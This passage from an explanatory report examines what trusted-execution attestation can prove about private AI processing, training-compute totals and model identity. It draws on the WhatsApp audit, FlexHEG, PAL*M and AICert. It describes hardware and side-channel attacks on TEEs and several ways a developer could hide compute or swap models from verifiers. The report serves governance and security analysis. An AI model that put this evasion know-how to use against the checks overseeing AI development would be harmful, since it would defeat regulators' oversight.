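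The low price matters because the industry defines the protection partly in economic terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the Confidential Computing Consortium, which aims to make access by a machine's owner "not an economically or logically viable attack". Suppose the data on a server is worth $50,000 to the server's owner. The attack would lose money if the equipment cost $170,000 but make money if it cost $1,000. This ignores labour and the risk of getting caught, which may matter more than the price of equipment to a cloud company with a reputation to lose.

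Some attacks need no physical access. The Unmitigated Risk timeline describes CacheWarp (2023) as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection. It also lists HyperTheft (2024), which extracted model weights through a side channel in the encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode, which let an attacker load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP. Vendors can patch some flaws of this kind, but not TEE.fail.

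### Leaks that need no broken hardware

Even with a perfect chip, the argument still depends on its second step, that the approved code gives nothing away. Sometimes the data is exposed before it reaches the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one common design in which the customer encrypts a prompt, the service provider decrypts it, and the provider passes the readable text to the TEE. An attestation report from that TEE can be accurate while the provider reads everything. This design is useful when, for example, a model's owner wants to hide the weights from the provider and nobody is trying to hide the prompts. To hide the prompts too, the customer has to encrypt them to the TEE's own key, as Cohere's customers do.

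Weights have the same weakness if they can be decrypted with a key held outside the TEE. Model owners usually encrypt the weights and let a key-management service release the decryption key to an attested program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that if the cloud provider runs that service, it essentially has access to the key. The provider could then bypass the release policy and decrypt the weights without accessing the TEE.

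Attestation cannot catch approved code that sends data out of the TEE, because the code is doing what it was approved to do. For example, WhatsApp's private system can search the web. When the model decides it needs current information, it writes a search query from the user's prompt and the relevant conversation. The program then sends the query, unencrypted, out of the TEE to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, so up to 500 characters derived from a private conversation can reach Meta per prompt. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the query, and users can see every query and switch the feature off. The design is open and probably sensible, but it makes Meta's general promise about messages too strong for anyone who leaves web search on.

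*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), the full report of the Trail of Bits audit, describes how approved code with a hidden flaw could pass attestation. A start-up program compares the hash of the operating system's kernel with the expected 32 bytes. If a dishonest engineer changed it to compare only the first four bytes, a computer could search for a malicious file that matches, because four bytes have only about 4.3 billion possible values. The altered program would behave normally in tests, Meta would publish its measurement as usual, and every later attestation would pass. The auditors rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem because outsiders could not have spotted such a change. Meta has since automated its builds and recorded where each binary came from, but at the time of the audit's final report, outsiders still could not rebuild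 the whole image from public source code.

The configuration files mentioned in the previous section were one of several gaps in the measurement. Trail of Bits also found that it left out the tables that tell an operating system what hardware it has. A hostile host could supply tables describing fake devices and use them to reach the virtual machine's memory, and the attestation report would still be valid. Meta fixed this with a start-up program that checks the tables, and closed the configuration file gap by rejecting dangerous values.

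The auditors also found faults in the attestation checks. WhatsApp's app did not put a fresh random number into each check, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys and reused them indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. The app also accepted the firmware version stated in the report without comparing it with the version in AMD's certificate, so compromised old firmware could have appeared to be new. The servers running the language models did not verify the GPU's attestation. Meta repaired the first two faults before launch. In its current white paper, Meta describes a GPU check that happens before the virtual machine finishes starting.

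Six Trail of Bits consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing Meta's system, with full access to the source code. They found no sign that Meta could see user data during processing or that the system kept it afterwards. Of their 28 findings, Meta resolved 16 and partly resolved four before launch, and left eight that the auditors rated low-severity or informational. Trail of Bits concludes that TEEs can support private AI features if the builders get hundreds of details right. Few TEE systems get a review this thorough, and a customer who looks only at the attestation report cannot tell which ones have.

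### What the host sees from outside

The host carries the encrypted traffic, so it knows when each request arrives and how big each answer is. Size alone can reveal information about the answer. Suppose a program labels messages "harmless" or "report to moderator" and encrypts the label without padding it. The labels have 8 and 19 characters, so anyone who sees the length of the encrypted reply can tell which label it contains. Meta says it conceals the size of traffic to its classification models for this reason.

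The WhatsApp service did not conceal the size of the language model's answers. Hess and colleagues imagine engineers training a model to reply at unusual length whenever a message contains certain keywords. They could then pick out conversations that mention those words by watching the size of the encrypted replies. The auditors recommended padding the answers to standard lengths. Meta left the issue unresolved, replying that the attack would be sophisticated and would leak only minimal information about users the attacker could not identify. That seems a fair assessment of the risk to one WhatsApp user, but a laboratory testing a secret model for a government might judge the same leak differently. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that reviewed the service separately, considers some risk of traffic analysis unavoidable in any practical implementation.

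A host that shares a processor with the TEE can learn more from the processor's cache, the small, fast memory that its programs share. The WhatsApp auditors noted that splitting a user's text into tokens might leak some of the text this way. Meta's white paper acknowledges that AMD puts some cache attacks outside SEV-SNP's protection and leaves software developers to defend against them.

### Guarded buildings

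Defenders of confidential computing answer the physical attacks by pointing out that large cloud companies guard their data centres, so few people can attach equipment to a server at Microsoft or Google. Intel and AMD designed their server TEEs to rely on the operator for physical security.

The defence is good against many adversaries. A hospital that runs an AI model on a large public cloud, for example, may worry about hackers, other customers or a dishonest administrator working remotely. The cloud company wants to keep all of them away from its machines, and its guards and cameras are evidence that it does. Attestation adds protection against software attacks, and the building's physical security covers much of what the chip does not.

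Physical security doesn't protect data that must stay secret from the company that owns the building, because that company employs the guards. Chuang and colleagues make a similar point about blockchain networks, which use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator and often admit any machine that passes attestation. A software firm that follows NVIDIA's advice and installs its model on a customer's premises is in the same position, as is anyone who uses a TEE in the AI company's own data centre. If the host is a state, it may also be able to order a private company to give it physical access to the machines.

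A customer cannot learn from attestation which of these situations applies. AMD's certificates identify the individual chip, but a report does not include the chip's location or who has physical access to it. At the time of the audit, WhatsApp's app would have accepted a genuine AMD processor even if an attacker had possession of it. Trail of Bits rated this a high-severity problem. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log, and NCC Group judged hardware attacks infeasible as long as the logs include device identities.

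Such a list improves protection against a thief, or an engineer who brings in a chip from elsewhere. But Meta decides which chips go on it and owns the building that houses them, so a user who fears Meta as a company still has to trust Meta. Hess and colleagues saw part of this problem. They recommended tamper-evident protection for the servers, custody records for each processor, and eventual verification of the physical security by outside parties, all of which rely on inspections and paperwork. Other TEE operators have begun checking that a machine is in a known cloud, or accepting only listed processors.

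Meta also makes it hard to target a particular user. An outside relay hides users' internet addresses, so an insider who has compromised one server cannot easily steer a chosen person's messages to it. This limits the harm but does not prevent it. If one of a thousand servers is compromised and requests are spread evenly at random, a user who sends 200 requests has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of reaching the compromised server at least once. Meta's own load balancer determines how evenly the requests are spread.

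### A claim that would be accurate

An AI company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, encrypts prompts to a key inside the TEE and publishes its code could fairly tell customers this:

"Our program processes your prompts in a trusted execution environment. If the chips and our published code work as designed, the cloud provider cannot use its software to read your prompts. The provider can still see when you write to us and roughly how long the answers are. Someone who physically tampers with the servers may be able to read your prompts, and we rely on the provider's security to prevent that."

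A company that runs its own data centre cannot just replace "the cloud provider" with "we" in this wording, because the last sentence would then mean that customers rely on the company to protect them from itself. The company would have to name an independent party that controls or inspects physical access to the machines, or stop saying that not even the company can read the data.

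## The claim that attestation shows how much compute was used

Many AI rules use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough guide to what the model can do. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, includes a strict threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

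Regulators mostly have to take developers' word for how much training compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that none of the EU, the US or the UK has set up an independent technical check on reported training compute. Attestation seems like a natural way to provide such a check, because a chip that can sign a report on its software could presumably also sign one on how much computation it has done.

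### Proposals and their stated limits

Ansari describes how a developer could use a TEE to show a regulator that total training compute stayed under a threshold, without revealing the model or its data. The idea draws on 2024 work by Heim and colleagues on measuring and classifying AI workloads. By Ansari's account, they judged detailed verification through TEEs "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", though they thought confidential computing was getting closer. Ansari rates the mechanism as still needing research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips.

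O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, propose that chips measure their own activity. Meters on the chip would count clock cycles or something similar, a TEE would ideally collect the readings, and a key unique to the device would sign them. They warn that an owner could tamper with the meters or the TEE, or split a training run between several data centres so that no single verifier sees the total. They leave open how to make TEEs work for this purpose across many GPUs and servers.

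*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding new hardware, known as FlexHEG, to AI chips. A developer could then prove that a model took "less than *X* total FLOP" without revealing the exact figure. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security.

All of these proposals involve equipment or software that somebody still has to build. The overclaim is to write as if existing attestation already shows how much compute was used, as in "The cluster passes attestation, so the regulator can see that the run stayed under 10²⁵ FLOP."

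A standard attestation report has hashes and version numbers but no count of operations. In the toy example from the first section, the original program's measurement is 949 whether it runs for a minute or for 90 days. A GPU that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would do 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in the minute and nearly 8 × 10²¹ in the 90 days.

The scope of the claim also matters. A regulator may want to know how much compute went into one model, or how much one chip or a whole data centre performed in a given period. A developer could honestly report the total for one model while training another that the total leaves out.

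### A program that counts its own work

The compute used to train one model is the easiest total to attest. The amount of computation in a training step depends on the model's size and the amount of data, so the training program can calculate it, keep a running total, and write that total into the report's data field with a hash of the finished weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists this kind of calculation, along with software profilers and hardware counters, as a way to count the operations in a declared workload, meaning a computation the prover has reported to the verifier.

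A program can count its own operations and include the total in its attestation report without new hardware. If the platform premises hold and a reviewer has confirmed that the code counts correctly, the verifier learns how many operations the program performed. But the total covers only one session of one program. Suppose a developer trains a model for 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, saves the weights, restarts the program from the saved weights and trains for another 9 × 10²⁴. Each report's figure is accurate and below 10²⁵, but the model has been trained for 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. To catch this, the program also has to include a hash of its starting weights in each report, and the verifier has to trace the reports back to a session that started from randomly initialized weights.

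Training data can also bring in computation done outside the attested program. A developer might use another large model to write the data, or hide partly trained weights in a file that looks like ordinary text. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls this FLOP "laundering". Counting operations inside the program won't reveal it, so somebody has to check where the data came from.

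### Counters in the chip

The program's total is a calculation of the work the GPU should have done, while a hardware counter records the work it did. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory traffic and power, according to a RAND study that Ansari cites. An attested program could read these counters and include the readings in its report.

But NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through firmware interfaces. A verifier would have to trust the GPU's firmware to report when the count started and whether anyone had reset it. Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest of three metering designs against a determined adversary, and suggests them for domestic regulation where cloud providers cooperate. A chip normally loads only firmware signed by its manufacturer, but Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker with physical access can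 sometimes bypass this check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right instant.

A compute estimate also depends on what is counted. A meter on the floating-point units would miss matrix multiplications that the chip performs on integers. Clock cycles cover both, and O'Gara and colleagues report Petrie's argument that they are relatively easy to track and hard to tamper with. But clock cycles give only an upper limit on the work done. A chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that runs for 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days, performs at most 10²² FLOP. Baker and colleagues estimate that AI chips achieve anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent of peak performance, so the true figure could be under 10²⁰ FLOP or as high as 9 × 10²¹.

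The ceiling is enough to show that a small developer stayed under 10²⁵ FLOP, because fewer than 1,000 of these chips cannot have reached that total in that time, whatever they were doing. A developer with 10,000 chips could have reached it, so the verifier needs more detailed evidence there.

More detailed evidence of compute use may weaken secrecy. Gloria Z points to CounterSEVeillance, an attack that uses performance counters to extract secrets from a TEE. This is possible because the operations a program performs depend partly on its data. A single total at the end of a run should reveal much less than a live feed of readings.

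Chip designers could build a meter for governance instead of reusing an existing one. In a design by Petrie that Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks each track a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would equal half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The time needed to develop and deploy such a meter is a bigger obstacle than the space it would take up on the chip. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take about four more years to become widespread.

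### Receipts that travel with the data

Even if every chip could reliably count its own work, the total for a training run would still be hard to find. Thousands of chips pass results back and forth, and the verifier has to add up their contributions without counting any twice.

In the FlexHEG design, each AI chip sits in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. In the version that Petrie and Aarne develop in most detail, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which attaches a kind of receipt.

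1. The operator turns each AI chip off and on again to clear any leftover data.
2. The guarantee processor creates a new session number for the chip and sets its FLOP count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor puts its whole log in front. The log lists every session whose work could have influenced the data, with a FLOP count for each.
4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

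If L is the receiver's log and M is the log that arrives with the data, the update for each session s is

L[s] ← max(L[s], M[s])

and the total behind any piece of data is the sum of L[s] over all sessions.

Petrie and Aarne give an example of the double counting that this prevents. Chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With a separate entry for each chip, A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which makes 3,000. The log takes up only about 30 megabytes for a million chips.

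Data from outside the cluster gets its own entry, with a hash and a size. An auditor can later inspect the data and vouch for its origin. Or the system could accept only data that is several months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate that if the hardware stopped each run at 10²⁶ FLOP and made everyone wait three months before using the result in a new run, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 30 months.

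The receipts make it possible to add up compute counts, but they don't ensure that each count is accurate. Petrie and Aarne assume that the guarantee processor already has an accurate count for its own chip, whether from performance counters, the code the chip runs, or its power use. The enclosure also has to withstand tampering by the owner, who has physical possession of it.

The log can also omit some of the compute used. If a hundred chips each try to write a solution to a problem and only the successful one passes its result on, the work of the other ninety-nine doesn't appear in the finished model's log. This gap, which Petrie and Aarne acknowledge, matters for developers who generate large amounts of machine-written reasoning for training and discard most of it.

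### Two honest counts of the same run

Even a perfect meter's reading can appear to conflict with an honest declaration of compute use. During training, chips often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later because fetching them from memory would be slower. Engineers therefore distinguish model FLOP, which exclude the repeated calculations, from hardware FLOP, which include them.

Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, counting model FLOP, and the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both figures are correct, but under a limit of 1.2 × 10²⁵ the run would be legal by the first count and illegal by the second. A rule that sets a threshold therefore has to specify which count applies.

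A dishonest developer could also use the difference to hide computation. The verifier in this example sees 5 × 10²⁴ operations that the declaration doesn't explain. They could be repeated calculations or a second training run five times the size of MIRI's strict threshold. Among other options, Baker and colleagues consider capping the number of hardware FLOP that a verifier will accept per declared model FLOP. A cap of 1 would leave the honest developer under suspicion, while a cap of 1.5 would clear them. But under a cap of 1.5, a dishonest developer who needed only 1.2 hardware FLOP per model FLOP could hide 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

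### From one server to a cluster

Papers on AI governance often say that confidential computing doesn't work across several GPUs. Petrie and colleagues wrote this in April 2025 but added that NVIDIA had suggested its next generation would support multi-GPU workloads. Ansari repeated the claim a year later, citing them. The claim now looks out of date for a single server, since Intel's checking service covers up to eight GPUs in one token.

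Attesting a training cluster is a much larger task than attesting one server. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's early release in April 2025 covered a single server with an AMD or Intel processor, but not several servers working together. O'Gara and colleagues say some frontier training runs use over 100,000 H100s. At eight GPUs per server, that is over 12,500 servers, each with its own CPU report. A verifier who collected every report would still need evidence that these machines, and no others, had worked on the same run.

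Baker and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit this by mixing chips that keep no records into a cluster of chips that do. They suggest that each chip check its neighbours' credentials before exchanging data, or that the CPU in charge list every chip in the signed record. Encrypted connections would help to keep outside chips from joining once the cluster is running. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, would use only about 3 percent of its computing power.

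In June 2026, Gloria Z described GPU support for confidential computing as less mature than CPU support. When a company says its training cluster "supports confidential computing", a regulator should ask whether the attestation covers each server separately or the whole cluster.

### The one percent problem

Even if every declared workload in a data centre has an accurate signed compute total, the regulator doesn't know whether the declarations leave out anything relevant.

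Attestation cannot settle this, because the host may be running a second virtual machine beside the attested one, or GPUs that never send a report. Gloria Z shows how little undeclared work it would take to matter. A data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and its operator uses 1 percent of that capacity for undeclared training:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

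10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

The undeclared run would therefore reach MIRI's strict threshold in less than four months. The data centre could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so the verifier would have to account for more than 99.6 percent of that capacity to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The calculation is rough, as Gloria Z says. No chip trains at its peak rate, and at half that rate the run would take 232 days. But an operator with ten such sites could split the work among them and finish in about 12 days at the peak rate, if splitting it added no overhead.

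### Catching a missing certificate

Baker and colleagues treat checking the declarations and checking that none are missing as separate tasks. In their on-chip scheme, AI chips sign workload certificates that record the code, model and data behind each result. They then ask how a verifier could tell that a prover had deleted a certificate or never made one.

One proposed scheme for measuring compute use through attestation depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, because a host can always decline to produce an attestation report. The approved software would make a certificate for every workload, whether the owner wanted one or not. Many chips let the owner switch secure boot off, so the vendor would have to remove that option or make its use detectable. One suggestion for detecting it is a counter that goes up on every clock cycle the chip runs without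 approved firmware.

With that in place, they list four ways to notice a gap:

| Method | What reveals a missing certificate | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Secure counter | The chip has counted more certificates than the verifier has received | The owner cannot reset or edit the counter |
| Continuous memory | The chip still holds every certificate since it started, including the missing one | The chip has had power throughout and can prove it |
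| Compute accounting | The GPU-hours on the certificates add up to less than the site's total | The verifier knows how many chips there are and how long they ran |
| Offline licensing | The chip loses performance unless the verifier confirms that certificates have arrived | The owner cannot forge a licence or bypass the lock |

The simplest way to detect missing certificates is a secure counter. The chip signs its count of certificates together with a nonce. If it reports 57 certificates and the verifier holds 55, two are missing. The count has to include certificates still in progress, because otherwise an owner could hide a workload by stopping it just before its certificate was complete.

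Continuous memory avoids the need for special storage, but a power cut erases it. The verifier might give the chip a password at startup and ask for it later, and a chip that has restarted in between will have lost the password. The verifier can't tell an accidental restart from a deliberate one, so a site with unreliable power would produce many ambiguous cases.

Compute accounting depends on facts from outside the chip. In a 30-day month, 10,000 GPUs have 7.2 million GPU-hours available. Suppose the certificates account for 7 million, and the operator says the GPUs were under repair for the other 200,000. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the GPUs could have performed 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP in those hours, nearly three quarters of MIRI's strict threshold. The verifier needs maintenance records or power readings to check the operator's explanation. An operator could also fit extra work into the declared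 hours by secretly running the chips faster than their rated speed.

Under offline licensing, the owner must hand over the certificates to keep the chips working. O'Gara and colleagues describe licences that carry the issuer's signature to prevent forgery, the identity of one chip to prevent sharing, and a serial number to prevent reuse. In a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, a chip without a current licence would drop to 1 percent of its performance. Intel already sells licences that unlock processor features, so the idea has a commercial precedent. But offline licensing gives the issuer power to disable somebody else's data centre, which rival states are unlikely to accept. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could issue its own licences from a few known chips while the verifier watches the traffic to them but cannot switch anything off.

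All four methods fail against an owner who can break the chip's security. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, on-chip checks will have design flaws that let an owner bypass them. They estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

### Estimates from outside the chip

A verifier who doesn't trust the chips could monitor them from outside, for example with power meters, and compare the chip-hours used with the work declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a process in which the data centre keeps a register of its activities, the verifier checks the entries, partly by re-running samples, and the operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation.

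The verifier needs to know how many chip-hours a declared workload should have taken. Baker and colleagues divide its model FLOP by the chip's peak rate and by the efficiency that a good engineer could achieve. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 50 percent efficiency, this gives 2 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 5.6 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumed 40 percent, the estimate would rise to 6.9 million, and a developer who achieved 50 percent could use the extra 1.4 million chip-hours for a secret run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Baker and colleagues therefore tell the verifier to assume high efficiency, but at an assumed 60 percent, an honest developer who achieved 50 percent would have more than 900,000 chip-hours to explain. They concede that the estimates may have significant error bars. A margin of 1 percent is far smaller than the errors in this example.

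Attested software could narrow the margin by recording how efficiently each declared job ran. It would also make it harder to claim credit for work that never happened, for example by declaring the same job twice. But those records cover only declared work, so the verifier still needs an outside count of chips and hours.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest that, instead of counting operations, inspectors could divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the updates that chips exchange while training a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the building and its cabling but not to any code. The method will get weaker as developers learn to train over slow connections. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion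 parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

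## The claim that attestation shows which model was trained or served

A compute total does not identify the model the computation produced. Many rules and contracts concern one particular model, such as the one an evaluator tested or one whose developer promised to use only licensed text. Governance researchers hope hardware can help here too. O'Gara and colleagues, for example, suggest it could support verifiable reports of the data and training techniques a developer used.

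A statement about which model was trained or served can contain up to four claims that need very different amounts of evidence. Suppose a hospital pays a company for access to Model A.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | These weights have the hash 7c1e | The weights and an agreed hashing rule |
| Output | Model A's weights produced this answer | Attested code that hashes the weights it loads and ties the hash to the answer |
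| Training | Model A's weights came from this code and this data | An attested training run whose code somebody has reviewed, or a record of the run that a verifier can partly repeat |
| Exclusion | No patient records and no other company's model went into Model A | Evidence about every stage of training, back to random weights, and a search of everything in the data |

People often offer evidence for one claim in support of another further down the table.

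Anyone who has the weights can check the identity claim by hashing them on an ordinary computer, without attestation. If the company keeps the weights secret, it has to compute the hash itself, and attestation can then show that a known program did so. The hospital can compare this hash with the one an evaluator recorded to learn whether both dealt with the same model, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model behaves well.

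### Which model is answering

Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software, asks in its Q&A *AI Attestation* whether attestation can prove which model is serving a customer's requests. It answers "Yes", on the grounds that the measurement in the attestation report covers the model's weights.

Attestation can identify the model if the weights are part of the image that the hardware measures at launch, because replacing them changes the measurement. But services often load the weights after launch, for instance because their owner releases the decryption key only to an attested machine. The attestation report would then look the same whether the program loaded Model A or a cheaper Model B. The GPU's report doesn't show which model was loaded either, since it covers firmware and settings, not the weights.

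The service's designers can close this gap by putting the expected hash of the weights in a measured configuration file and having the start-up program refuse weights that don't match. According to Gloria Z., Tinfoil already commits to its configuration this way, with a measured command line that fixes the contents of a configuration file and a boot program that enforces what the file requires.

The program can also hash the weights as it loads them and report the hash with each answer. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system that does this on a server with Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100. In simplified form, the data field of the attestation report becomes

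d = H(H(W) ‖ H(t) ‖ H(x) ‖ H(y))

where W is the weights, x the question, y the answer and t the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that a model reads. The tokenizer matters because the same weights give different answers if something else cuts up the text. In a conversation, the program also hashes the earlier questions and answers, because they influence the next one.

The program has to hash the weights it uses. If it hashes a file on the host's disk and then opens the file again to load the model, the host can swap the file in between. PAL\*M hashes its inputs only after they are in protected memory.

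Hashing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about 15 gigabytes, took 27 of the 43 seconds that PAL\*M needed to produce a proof for a single prompt. In a session of 50 prompts, hashing took 28 of 256 seconds, because the program hashes the weights only once. At the same speed, hashing a one-terabyte model would take about half an hour.

*Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a set of slides by Asokan, one of PAL\*M's designers, describes a faster method. The program generates a signing key when it starts, has the hardware attest to that key once, and then signs each answer with it. The group tested this on the system from *Laminator* (2024), its earlier work on small models. Producing a new attestation report for every answer added between 39 and 3,955 percent to the running time, while signing each answer added between 0.17 and 1.17 percent.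 But the verifier then has to assume that the weights in memory stay the same for as long as the program uses the key, and that nobody steals the key.

Chuang and colleagues have extracted signing keys from Intel machines, although Fortanix tells customers that nobody can realistically forge a report because the key never leaves the hardware. Fortanix does warn that checking a valid report against the wrong reference values creates false assurance. For example, a company could replace Model A with a cheaper model and publish the new hash under the old name. The hospital would notice only if somebody had kept the old hash.

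Some services use a router, a program that sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Asokan lists the attestation of routers as future work. Until routers can be attested, evidence that Model A produced one answer doesn't show that it produced the others.

### Two models with one hash

A good hash function still gives two models the same hash if the rule for applying it leaves something out. Suppose a tiny model has four weights, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the rule is to hash the numbers in that order. One program arranges them in a square row by row, and another column by column:

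| | Arrangement | Output for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | First row 1, 2; second row 3, 4 | (1, 3) |
| Model Q | First row 1, 3; second row 2, 4 | (1, 2) |

P and Q give different answers, but their hashes are identical because the rule ignores the arrangement. Gloria Z warns that a developer could create this kind of gap while trying to hide a model's architecture.

A matching hash also doesn't rule out changes made to the weights after hashing. Companies often quantize a model before serving it, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits to save memory. If a program hashes the original weights and then quantizes them, the hash will match no matter how crude the rounding was. The served model may then perform noticeably worse than the one an evaluator tested.

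A sound rule therefore covers the values of the weights and the name, shape, order and number format of every block. It also either applies to the weights after the last conversion or has the program record the conversion. PAL\*M records quantization by hashing the model before and after, which added about 5 percent to the quantization time for Llama 3.1 8B.

### What the largest providers offer

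*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to oversee AI models in use. It relies on documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published by May 2026. None of the four offered attested answers through their customer APIs.

Google sells confidential virtual machines and runs an attestation service, and Amazon sells isolated compartments on its CPUs. But a customer who calls Gemini through Google's Vertex AI, or any model through Amazon's Bedrock, receives no attestation report with the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any confidential inference. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology, and expects that providers could adapt their existing infrastructure within two to three years.

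Ansari also looked for a certificate on each answer that identifies the input, the weights and the TEE. No provider offered one, and Ansari's rating implies that it needs another five to ten years of research. That estimate seems pessimistic for small models, because PAL\*M already produces such evidence on a single GPU. But nobody has demonstrated it for a model spread over many servers.

Anthropic and Google attach cryptographic signatures to parts of a model's reasoning so that their own servers can recognise the text when a customer sends it back. Customers could mistake the signatures for this certificate. The company's infrastructure makes these signatures, and they don't cover the whole path from question to answer. An outsider who checks one still has to trust the company about which model produced the text.

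Ansari's findings cover only four large providers. Cohere and Tinfoil sell access to models with attestation, and WhatsApp's app checks attestation for its users. Google has run a Gemini model inside a TEE for AVERI's evaluation. But ordinary customers of the companies with the strongest models mostly have to trust those companies about which model they are served.

### Attesting a training run

A verifier can't check how a company made Model A by training it again and comparing hashes. As *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two runs of exactly the same procedure from different random starting points end with different weights, and both are valid. Even from the same starting point, small variations in how the hardware calculates lead to different final weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* concludes that an auditor cannot be sure that a set of weights resulted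 from a given set of inputs.

Attested training addresses this by collecting evidence during the run. The training program runs in a TEE, hashes the data, settings and starting weights as it reads them, and hashes the finished weights. The hardware then signs the hashes together. Researchers call this property attestation because the verifier wants to know a property of a model or dataset, such as which data a model was trained on.

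*Laminator* introduced the first such framework for machine learning. It used Intel SGX to attest training runs of small classifiers for tables, images and text. SGX could not run large language models efficiently, so PAL\*M, from the same research group, uses Intel TDX and a GPU.

Large datasets stay on an ordinary disk, where the host can alter them, and training programs read them in random order. An ordinary hash of the records in the order of reading would change from run to run. PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. For records d₁, d₂ and so on, it multiplies their hashes together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime q:

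M = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … mod q

With 997 in place of q and record hashes of 12, 30 and 7, the result is 526 whatever order the program reads the records in. If the host changes the last record so that its hash is 8, the result becomes 886. Each record's number goes into its hash, so the host can't hand over record 8 when the program asks for record 5.

Mithril Security, a startup, built AICert, a tool for certifying how a developer trained a model. The company had earlier altered an open model to spread misinformation while still passing standard benchmarks, and uploaded it to a public site. Millet's *AICert v1.0* presents the tool as a response to that risk. AICert hashes the training code and data, and a virtual security chip in Microsoft's cloud signs a model card that ties those hashes to the finished weights. Anyone with the card could tell that the altered model was not the original.

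| System | Hardware | Training that the developers have attested | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Laminator* | Intel SGX, no GPU | Small classifiers | At most 0.32% |
| PAL\*M | Intel TDX and one H100 | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch; fine-tuning of models with up to 8 billion | 0.01% to 5.6% from scratch; 0.1% to 2.3% for fine-tuning |
| AICert | Virtual security chip on Microsoft's cloud | Fine-tuning only, as a proof of concept | None, according to its documentation |

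Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller dataset. The higher figures for PAL\*M come from runs that left the dataset on disk and hashed each record as the program read it. The overheads are low and unlikely to be the main obstacle to attested training.

Scale is a bigger limit. PAL\*M's GPT-2 run took under seven hours on one H100, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s provides that much GPU time in a quarter of a second. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work. Their formal proof that the protocol resists a dishonest host also excludes physical and side-channel attacks, which matter when the developer owns the data center. AICert is at an earlier stage, and its documentation includes a warning against running it in production.

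*Atlas* (2025) aims to cover the whole pipeline, from training to deployment, and combines trusted hardware with public logs. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that it leaves the GPU outside the protected area, although the GPU does most of the computation in training a large model. They add that it hashes whole files, so a host could change a dataset after it is hashed and before it is read.

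### Approved code that does not train

All of these systems sign hashes of a program's inputs and outputs. Somebody has to read the code and settings to determine whether training happened in between.

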